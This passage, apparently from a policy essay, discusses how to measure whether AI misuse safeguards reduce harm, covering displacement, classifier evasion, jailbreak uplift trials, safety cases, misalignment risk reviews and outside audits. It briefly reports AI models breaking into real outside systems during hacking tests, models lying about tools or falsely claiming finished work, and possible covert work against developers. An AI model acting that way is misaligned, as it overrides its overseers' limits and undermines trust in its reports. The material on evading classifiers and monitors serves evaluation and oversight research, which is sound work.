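Suppose a product has 1,000 fewer harmful successes, but between 20% and 70% of those 1,000 happen elsewhere instead. If the displaced successes are equally severe, and the safeguard prevents nothing on other products, the net reduction is between 300 and 800. The table shows how severity changes those bounds.

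| Share that succeed elsewhere | Half as severe | Equally severe | Twice as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 800 | 600 |
| 70% | 650 | 300 | −400 |

The share has to count only blocked attackers who succeed with another product. If 80% of blocked attackers try another product and half of those succeed, the share is 40%.

Research on banned online communities gives some idea of what to expect when attackers go elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose members moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new sites, so displacement was incomplete. But r/The_Donald's members showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization after the move.

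AI misuse probably moves more easily than a community, which loses members when it moves because people go where their audience is. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with fraud needs only another chatbot. FAR.AI argues that a refused attacker will probably try several models, and its prices show how cheap that can be. This suggests that attackers can switch, but FAR.AI did not measure how many do. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes hacking and influence operations that used several companies' models. If such a group loses one account, it may just do more of its work with another model.

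The severity of an attack on a safeguard depends on what other models can do. Anthropic's draft scale for rating such attacks compares the help an attacker gains with the tools available at the time. In its example, tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but adds nothing now that every scanner detects the flaw. Blocking attackers likewise protects little if a competitor's model gives equally good help, but attackers who leave a model that is far ahead will get worse help elsewhere.

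Closed models' lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, can be short. On AISI's tests of hacking ability, recent open-weight models did as well as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to 10 months. An estimate of displaced harm therefore needs a date, and evaluators should recalculate the severity when a strong open model comes out.

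The net effect can also be larger than the reduction on the product. Someone who gets a warning or loses an account may conclude that all AI companies are watching and stop trying on any product, and companies that share information about an attacker can all block them. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 prevented successes happen elsewhere at equal severity, but the safeguard also prevents 300 that would have happened on other products. The net reduction is then 1,000 − 200 + 300 = 1,100. An analyst who accounts only for displacement would assume it could be at most 1,000.

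The 20% and 70% figures are invented, and a company can't estimate the real share from its own logs. It can compare harm on other products before and after the launch, if their owners provide the data, or follow public forums where people recommend models for misuse. Until someone has such data, publishing the range is more honest than publishing a single number from the middle.

### What quiet logs mean

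Suppose a classifier's weekly alerts fall from 1,000 to 400. If it still detects 80% of harmful attempts, attempts have fallen from 1,250 to 500. But if its detection rate has dropped from 80% to 32%, there are still 1,250 attempts, and the classifier now misses most of them. Even if attempts did fall, the attackers may have gone elsewhere rather than given up.

| Further evidence | Attackers gave up | Attackers evade detection | Attackers left |
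|---|---|---|---|
| People label conversations without alerts | Little harm | Harm the classifier missed | Little harm |
| Testers send newly written attacks | Most cause alerts | Many cause none | Most cause alerts |
| Later use by accounts with past alerts | Harmless or none | Harmful, without alerts | Little or none |
| Other companies' logs and public forums | No increase | No increase, but new methods may circulate | Increase in similar attempts |

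Checking for evasion first makes sense because the company can do that alone. If testers send 200 new attacks and the classifier flags about 160, the 80% detection rate probably still holds. If it flags only 64, the logs probably show few alerts because attackers are evading the classifier. The testers' attacks may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so people should also label a stratified sample of conversations that caused no alert.

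Telling the other two explanations apart is harder, because an inactive account looks the same whether its owner has given up or moved to a competitor. A banned user who returns under another name adds to the difficulty by looking like one user leaving and another joining. Shared payment details or devices can reveal some of these returns. Evidence about people who really have left has to come from wherever they went.

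## Judge safeguards against rising capability and harms too rare to count

The hours testers need to break a safeguard show how hard it is to defeat, but not what an attacker gains by defeating it. That gain is the model's uplift, which is how much it adds to what the attacker could do without it. Uplift tends to grow with each new model, so expected harm can rise even if the pass-through rate stays the same. Suppose a company's new classifier halves the pass-through rate from 2% to 1%, while the company's new model triples the uplift from each success. With the same number of attempts, expected harm rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The classifier would need to cut the pass-through rate to about 0.67% to keep expected harm unchanged.

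### Test each new model with and without its safeguards

An uplift trial can separate a safeguard's effect from the model's capability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak.

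The people with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than either of the other groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The jailbreak got answers out of the model, but apparently they weren't good enough to help. Anthropic warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. With eight people per group, the trial had 80% power only for differences of about 1.5 standard deviations, so the jailbreak could have provided some useful help that the trial didn't detect.

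A company could repeat this trial for every major model. Here are invented average scores, out of 100, for three models in a row.

| | Internet only | Unguarded model | Guarded model with the best known jailbreak | Uplift without the safeguard | Uplift that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 20 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Model C | 20 | 80 | 26 | 60 | 6 |

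Model A is safe because it can't provide uplift even without its safeguard. Someone who tested only the guarded version would see a perfect result and might trust the same safeguard on model B. Between models B and C, the share of uplift that gets through the safeguard falls from 20% to 10%, but the amount rises from 4 points to 6. That rise comes from model C's greater capability, since the safeguard blocks 54 points of uplift on model C and only 16 on model B.

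If the company changed the safeguard between B and C, it should also test model C with the old one. If the old safeguard still let through 20%, 12 points of uplift would get through, so the new version removed 6 of them. (Scores are only a rough guide to harm. Two extra points may change nothing, or they may supply the one step an attacker was missing.)

How much harm a model appears to add depends as much on the comparison as on the model. Anthropic's report compares against what attackers could do with only the tools of 2023. Comparing against today's tools, including other companies' models, would usually show less added harm, and is the right way to measure what a single release adds. But if every company uses only this comparison, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total help available to attackers keeps growing, so I would report both.

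Anthropic's report also calls for repeating the test when the company puts an existing model into a new product or offers a new form of access, such as letting customers train the model further. Even without such changes, it calls for a repeat at least once a year.

### Zero recorded cases

For the worst harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a company may have no recorded cases to compare. If it checks n conversations and finds none, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result solves:

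(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a rate of about 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, finding zero cases in 1 million conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per million, at 95% confidence. On a product with 1 billion conversations a week, that is up to 3,000 cases a week. To lower the limit to one case a week, the company would have to check 3 billion conversations, or three weeks of all its traffic, and find no cases.

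That limit assumes the check never misses. If the grader catches only a fifth of real cases, the limit is five times as high, at 15 per million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how the count can depend on the search. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which the models had broken into real outside systems. It then discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

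Finding all four again is mildly reassuring. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and incidents that an earlier search found may be easier to find than the rest.

Before-and-after comparisons can't show whether a safeguard prevents harms this rare, because the count is zero in both periods. Suppose that without a safeguard, a catastrophe would happen once every 20 years on average, and that the safeguard cuts this risk by 90%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 95.1% without the safeguard and 99.5% with it. Someone who initially thought the safeguard was equally likely to work this well or do nothing should raise the probability that it works from 50% to only 51% after a year without a catastrophe. Comparison countries and synthetic controls don't help, since their counts are zero too.

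In a March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. That record is good evidence against frequent failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. It also covers only one model, and the next may fail at a different rate.

### Count near misses

Near misses, such as blocked attempts at misuse, are common enough to count. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". Blocked attempts are at least evidence that a clean record isn't simply due to nobody trying.

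The number of near misses detected is a poor measure of a safeguard because it rises when detection improves. It is more useful to count harmful requests that get past one layer of protection but are caught by a separate one. Anthropic runs fast classifiers during conversations and slower, more powerful ones afterwards. Suppose the slow classifiers find 100 serious requests a month that the fast ones missed before an update, and 60 a month after it. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. If the number of attempts and the slow classifiers' accuracy stayed the same, the fast classifiers have improved, even though no catastrophe occurred before or after the update.

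A company can also count the days on which a working jailbreak is publicly available. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, widely known jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. Over a 90-day weapons project, that could still mean 9 to 18 days of access. Whether the safeguard is still adequate depends on whether the attacker needs steady help over weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes. The company acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without the model.

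The expectation also depends on fast repairs. Anthropic can retrain a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in an hour or two, though deploying it may take days. In one test, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the test was fixed, so adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often.

### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

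The company has to combine these pieces of evidence to reach a decision. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that risk is below some level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer. The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

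The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. It then hires a red team, people who try to get those requests past the safeguards, and records how many requests each member has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. A partly useful answer counts as a fraction of a fulfilled request.

Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells members when it would have banned them and adds to their totals the time it takes to get a new account. A different team measures that time. Finally, the developer fits a curve to the results.

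The curve goes into an uplift model, whose main equation is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers people who are willing to spend different amounts of time. Safeguards enter only by using up that time:

chance of success with safeguards after (r/Q + E) weeks = chance without safeguards after r/Q weeks

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has made, Q is how many they would make each week with an unguarded model, and E is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker would make 20 requests a week, and the red team needs six hours to get each one past the safeguards. Evasion then adds 120 hours, or three 40-hour weeks, to each week of work. The attacker would need four weeks with the guarded model to do what would take one week with the unguarded one.

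The chances of success below are invented.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 4.1% | 0.55% |

With 20 attempts a year, the guarded model adds 0.084 successes a year (20 × 0.42%), or about one every 12 years. The unguarded model would add 0.79 a year. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the guarded model's added harm would average $84 million a year. A developer whose limit was 0.1 added successes a year could release the guarded model.

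Most of the inputs are guesses, even if informed ones.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts' judgment |
| Damage per success | Experts' judgment |
| Time attackers will spend | Experts' judgment |
| Chance of success without AI | Experts' judgment |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Experts' judgment, using tests of what the model can do |
| Requests per week | Experts' judgment, using the same tests |
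| Time to evade the safeguards | Red-team results, extended beyond the hours tested |

If there are 30 attempts a year instead of 20, the added successes rise to 0.126 and the same model fails the test, but nobody knows the number of attempts precisely enough to tell 20 from 30.

In the same example, a more capable model increases the harm without changing the company's red-team results. Suppose the next model gives an attacker as much help in one week as this one gives in three, and the red team still needs six hours per request. If the chance of success rises linearly between the invented figures, the next model with its safeguard would add about 0.54 successes a year, more than six times as many as the current one.

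Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions in the model. They say that some are false but that developers can make all of them cautious. One is that the number of attempts a year is fixed, although a more capable AI model might attract more people. Another is that each attempt is independent, which is false if many attackers use the same published jailbreak.

Under the safety case, the red team keeps working after launch, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. To check that a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. Risk took three months to cross the limit in the simulation, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The delay would be shorter if a better model sped up those projects. A month would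 be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days. The researchers leave such threats as an open problem.

The argument also fails if the safeguards aren't running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report of the same name, notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the eleven-month gap in its classifiers' coverage.

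### When the model's limits keep risk low

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. An inability case is an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a control case is an argument that safeguards contain the ability. Real safety cases often combine the two, and it matters which one the conclusion mainly depends on.

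Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) mixes them when it assesses misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own rather than a malicious user's. It concludes that the risk is low because the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and monitoring and other measures would probably prevent much of the harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's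 internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

We can't assume that reasoning carries over to the next model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would miss half of its attempts. The risk is 0.05%. If that 1% rises to 50% for the next model, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though its alignment and safeguards are no worse. To bring the risk back to 0.05%, the safeguards could miss only one attempt in 100. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

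It is also getting harder to show that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm. In a 2025 review, METR cited Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities as one reason to think that hidden misalignment wouldn't lead to significant sabotage. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that these couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends and information that Anthropic supplied.

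By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR still considered the catastrophic risk from them low. A company in this position should build the control case before it needs one, since it may not know in advance which model will be too capable for the inability case to hold.

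### Whether the estimates are too soft to use

Critics can fairly object that multiplying guesses gives a number that looks more scientific than it is. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that nobody could make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons. It therefore set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. Written arguments can also fail to support their conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this failure in the company's February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

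Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. The company has to decide whether to release its product either way, and without a model it would rely on the same guesses without stating them, so nobody could challenge them. I find this persuasive for comparisons, but much less so for absolute levels of risk. In the worked example, the safeguards remove 89% of the risk that the AI adds. The number of attempts and the damage from each success cancel out, so they don't affect that percentage, but it still depends on the guessed chances of success and on how long attackers will keep trying.

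The absolute estimate is far less stable. If the true number of attempts could be anywhere from 5 to 100 a year, the guarded model adds between 0.02 and 0.42 successes a year. That range includes the developer's limit of 0.1, so the developer can't claim to have met it. The developer could plan for 100 attempts, but it would then need safeguards that let through about a quarter as much added risk. Clymer and colleagues warn that combining cautious assumptions like this can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily, so the developer should publish the estimate under both the likeliest and the most cautious assumptions.

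## Judge a safeguard from outside the company

A regulator who reads a company's risk estimate, or its claim that harm has fallen, usually can't see the conversations it is based on. How much a regulator, auditor or researcher can find out depends on their access.

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Whether the company defined its claim and whether its figures agree | Whether the figures are right |
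| Repeated tests through the product | Whether the safeguard stops chosen requests, and when that changes | How often real users make such requests |
| Public or donated conversations | Rough rates of ordinary failures | Most deliberate misuse, and new kinds of use |
| Internal logs and staff | Prevalence, pass-through rate and comparisons between groups | Harm on other products, and anything the company didn't record |

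Outsiders can catch some errors from public statements alone. Anyone could notice that Anthropic had given two definitions of its 85% cut in blocked biology requests, but only someone with access to its logs could check which was correct.

Testers can learn more by sending the same requests every week, from several countries and from free and paid accounts. A daily test of Grok in January 2026 might have shown whether X switched on its wider block before announcing it. Reuters found that the share of its prompts for which Grok produced sexualized images fell from 82% to 67% between rounds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, testers need about 130 prompts per round, more than twice as many as Reuters used. They should also add new prompts each time, because a company may have fixed its safeguard only for the old ones.

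Even a good series of tests covers only the version the testers can reach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on how a company operates, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. For example, nobody testing the public Claude apps could have discovered that Anthropic's biology classifiers weren't running on its contractors' conversations.

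### Replay on public conversations

OpenAI's internal replays use recent private conversations, which outsiders can't get. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, by OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026), tests whether WildChat can replace those private conversations. WildChat's million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT's models.

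Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations. An AI grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behavior, and the rates it found served as predictions of the rates in live ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of about 11.

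The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. A few very large errors probably account for much of that average, since most predictions were far closer. WildChat is a poor source for these behaviors because it contains few long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages.

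A threefold error is about as large as the effect of a safeguard that cuts harm by 70%, so an outsider should compare two replays, one with the safeguard and one without, as with internal replays. If 100,000 replies in each replay include 30 harmful ones without the safeguard and 9 with it, the estimated fall is 70%, with an interval of roughly 37% to 86%.

To do this, the outsider needs both versions, but companies often retire the old one. Sheahan and Carroll also ran their models with the safeguards used in live traffic, which may be missing from the version that developers can buy. Their grader could also read the models' private reasoning. When they hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error across the categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

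The same method can compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to find anything misaligned in the answers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, the two rankings were almost identical. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so I don't find the agreement very reassuring.

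### An audit of AI companions

Researchers can also recruit users or ask them to donate their chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches to study how chatbots respond to people who are distressed, seeking help or expressing strong beliefs. It drew on 145 usable donated conversations from the companion services Character.AI and Replika, and 386 conversations from a study in which 110 people talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week for four weeks.

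An AI grader sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress with an outside cause, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. Chu and colleagues then estimated how likely each type of reply was in each state. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask distressed users a follow-up question. The estimated chance fell by 6.5 percentage points a week for distress with an outside cause and by 8.3 points a week for distress from within, such as guilt or sadness.

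The users might have changed instead of the chatbot, for example by bringing up different problems in later weeks. Chu and colleagues found no detectable change in the mix of user states (p = 0.58). When they adjusted the replies to match the first week's mix, follow-up questions across all states fell by 6.3 points, compared with 6.2 before the adjustment, so a changing mix of states doesn't explain the decline.

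People may still have disclosed more painful things within the same state. A simpler analysis of the observed replies confirmed the decline for distress with an outside cause, but the decline for distress from within was no longer statistically significant. The audit also doesn't show why the replies changed. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions, and wiping that memory for a random half of the users in the last week would have tested whether the memory caused the change.

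This check covers only the GPT-4.1 study. For the companion services, people chose which conversations to donate, so a difference between Replika and Character.AI may come from differences between the donors. The 47 Replika conversations also average 564 messages and replies but have a median of 30, because a few very long ones dominate the data.

The grader caught only about a third of the replies that pushed back, set a boundary or referred someone to outside help. An auditor who used it to check a new referral safeguard would greatly undercount the chatbot's referrals. But the audit still shows why a safeguard for vulnerable users needs testing over weeks of use. A test that sends one message to a new account can't detect that a chatbot gradually stops asking questions.

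### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

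Such redactions can leave readers with little to check. In November METR published its conclusions on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

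A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full text because it could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, though it at least knows on which points.

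OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, each with a narrower task:

- Six people from Apollo Research have four months to study whether models might covertly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
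- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyze the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

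NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

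The subject matter of these first assessments limits what they can show about deployed safeguards more than the missing Slack messages do. OpenAI says the assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They could reveal serious problems there without showing whether a filter on ChatGPT reduces harm among its users.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest powers over the models themselves. Its AI Act imposes binding duties. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* explains that the Act covers general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, and that the code of practice that helps companies comply is voluntary. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

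Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which include reporting and, for the largest models, managing systemic risk (National Law Review describes both parts).

Four other laws matter here. The table gives their main requirements as lawmakers passed them.

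| Law | What companies must measure or disclose | Limit as evidence about a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | The accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation; for the largest platforms, also yearly risk assessments and independent audits | Accuracy isn't the same as an effect on harm |
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | Written risk assessments, including a new one before any significant change to the service | A forecast of risk, with no required test of the result |
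| California SB 53 (2025) | A published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and reports of critical incidents to the state | Covers catastrophic risks, where counts are usually zero |
| California SB 243 (2025) | For companion chatbots, a published protocol on suicide and, from July 2027, yearly counts of crisis referrals | Referrals rise with users and with better detection |

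None of these laws requires a company to estimate what would have happened without a safeguard. The crisis referrals in SB 243 have the same flaw as CyberTipline reports.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outsiders what they need. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines, partly to study whether these companies' measures against systemic risks work. But lawmakers wrote this Act and the Online Safety Act mainly for platforms and search engines, so a chatbot's duties depend on whether it counts as either.

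### Australia's social media age limit

A government can plan how to evaluate a rule when it makes the rule, as Australia did with its age limit for social media. In November 2024, Parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The law took effect on December 10, 2025, and requires an independent review within two years. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also planned its own evaluation to follow children and their parents over time, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as the lead academic partner.

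Researchers had a year between the law's passage and its start to measure how children were doing. Without that baseline, the evaluation would have to rely on counts of closed accounts. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026, but one child can have several and open new ones.

Australia's social media age limit started everywhere in the country on the same day, so no region without the rule can serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, much as they could compare requests on either side of a classifier's threshold. That would measure the effect of gaining access at 16, not the effect of spending several earlier years without it. It would also miss effects on both groups, such as friends moving their conversations to another app. To measure those effects, researchers could compare Australian children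 with children in other countries, if both groups would have followed similar trends without the rule.

A regulator planning an age limit or a filter for chatbots could choose the outcomes and collect the baseline in the same way, but improve on this by using a lottery to give regions different start dates.

### How to judge a claimed fall of 70%

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors can't simply verify companies' safety claims, because those claims aren't structured or standardized enough for anyone to verify cleanly. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same is true of most claims about safeguards.

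Suppose a company launches a filter and announces that harmful responses fell 70% between January and June, from 10 to 3 per 100,000. A regulator should ask nine questions:

1. What is the denominator? If weekly responses tripled from 100 million to 300 million, the number of harmful ones fell only 10%, from 10,000 to 9,000.
2. Was the baseline normal? If the rate had averaged 6 over the previous year, January was a spike, and June is only 50% below the average.
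3. Did the same version of the grader label both months? If not, the company should regrade January's conversations.
4. Did the traffic mix change? The company should reweight January's results to June's mix of requests.
5. What else changed in those months? The answer should cover new models, new instructions, price changes and news. The company can then replay June's requests with the filter on and off.
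6. What happened in a comparison group without the filter?
7. How wide is the interval? If the company graded 100,000 responses in each month, it found 10 harmful ones and then 3, and the true change could be anything from a fall of about 90% to a slight rise. With a million in each month, the fall is between about 55% and 80%.
8. How many false refusals did the filter add?
9. How much of the harm moved to other accounts or products?

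Here is how the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 could divide up the fall, assuming that replay matches live traffic.

| Measurement | Harmful responses per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| January, as published | 10 |
| January, with June's grader | 8 |
| The same, reweighted to June's traffic mix | 6 |
| June's requests and new model, filter off | 4 |
| June's requests and new model, filter on | 3 |

The filter cut harmful responses by 25%, from 4 to 3. The rest of the announced fall came from changes in the grader, the users and the model. A comparison group with those same changes but no filter should have gone from 10 to about 4, which would be a useful check on the replay.

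Whether the 25% is worth having depends on the answers to the last two questions. If the filter blocks 40 harmless requests for each harmful response it prevents, the regulator has to weigh the blocked requests against the prevented responses. The regulator also has to subtract any harm that moved elsewhere.

A company that can answer only the first two questions may have shown that its measured rate fell, but it hasn't shown that the filter caused the drop.

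### Records to require before launch

The power to demand information is useless if the information no longer exists. A regulator should therefore require some records before a safeguard launches.

| Record | What nobody can do without it |
|---|---|
| The date each country, product and user group got the safeguard, including quiet tests | Find a comparison group or the true start date |
| The grader's exact version, instructions and threshold, with the human labels used to check it | Tell a change in harm from a change in the grader |
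| A random sample of conversations from before and after launch, including unflagged ones | Regrade, reweight or replay |
| The old model and safeguard, in working order | Separate their effects by replay |
| Each classifier score, with the threshold in force at the time | Compare requests just above and below the threshold |
| A dated plan naming the main outcome and the pass mark | Rule out that the company chose its measure afterwards |

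The chance to collect data from before a launch can pass quickly. The study of Google's revised warning had only about three weeks of such data.

Most of these records contain little or no personal information, and I see no good privacy argument against keeping them. The sample of conversations is more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and suicidal thoughts, and a stored copy can leak or end up in a court case. Keeping every conversation in case a regulator asks would create a serious risk to millions of people in order to study a harm that affects far fewer.

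A small sample reduces that risk a great deal. On a product with 400 million conversations a week, keeping a random 20,000 a week for 13 weeks before launch and 13 weeks after would mean storing 0.005% of the traffic. If 10 in every 100,000 conversations were harmful before launch, the pre-launch sample would include about 26 harmful conversations, barely enough to detect a halving of the rate. Keeping ten times as many conversations would give a much better estimate and still leave out more than 99.9% of the traffic.

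The company can remove identifying details, restrict who may read the sample, and delete it on a fixed date. Before deleting it, the company should run any new grader on the old conversations and save the results. It can keep the labels, categories and scores for longer than the text, but nobody can regrade a conversation once its text is gone.

Temporary chats and chats from people who opt out of data sharing are harder to include in the estimate. Leaving them out may hide deliberate misuse, but storing them would break a promise to users. If its privacy terms allow it, the company could grade a random sample of these chats before their normal deletion and keep only the totals. The regulator could then never recheck that part of the estimate.

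At launch, the company can give the regulator digital fingerprints of the plan and the grader, then add one for each week's sample as it collects that sample. If the company later gives those files to an auditor, the fingerprints will show whether anyone has altered them, so the regulator doesn't need to store any conversations itself.
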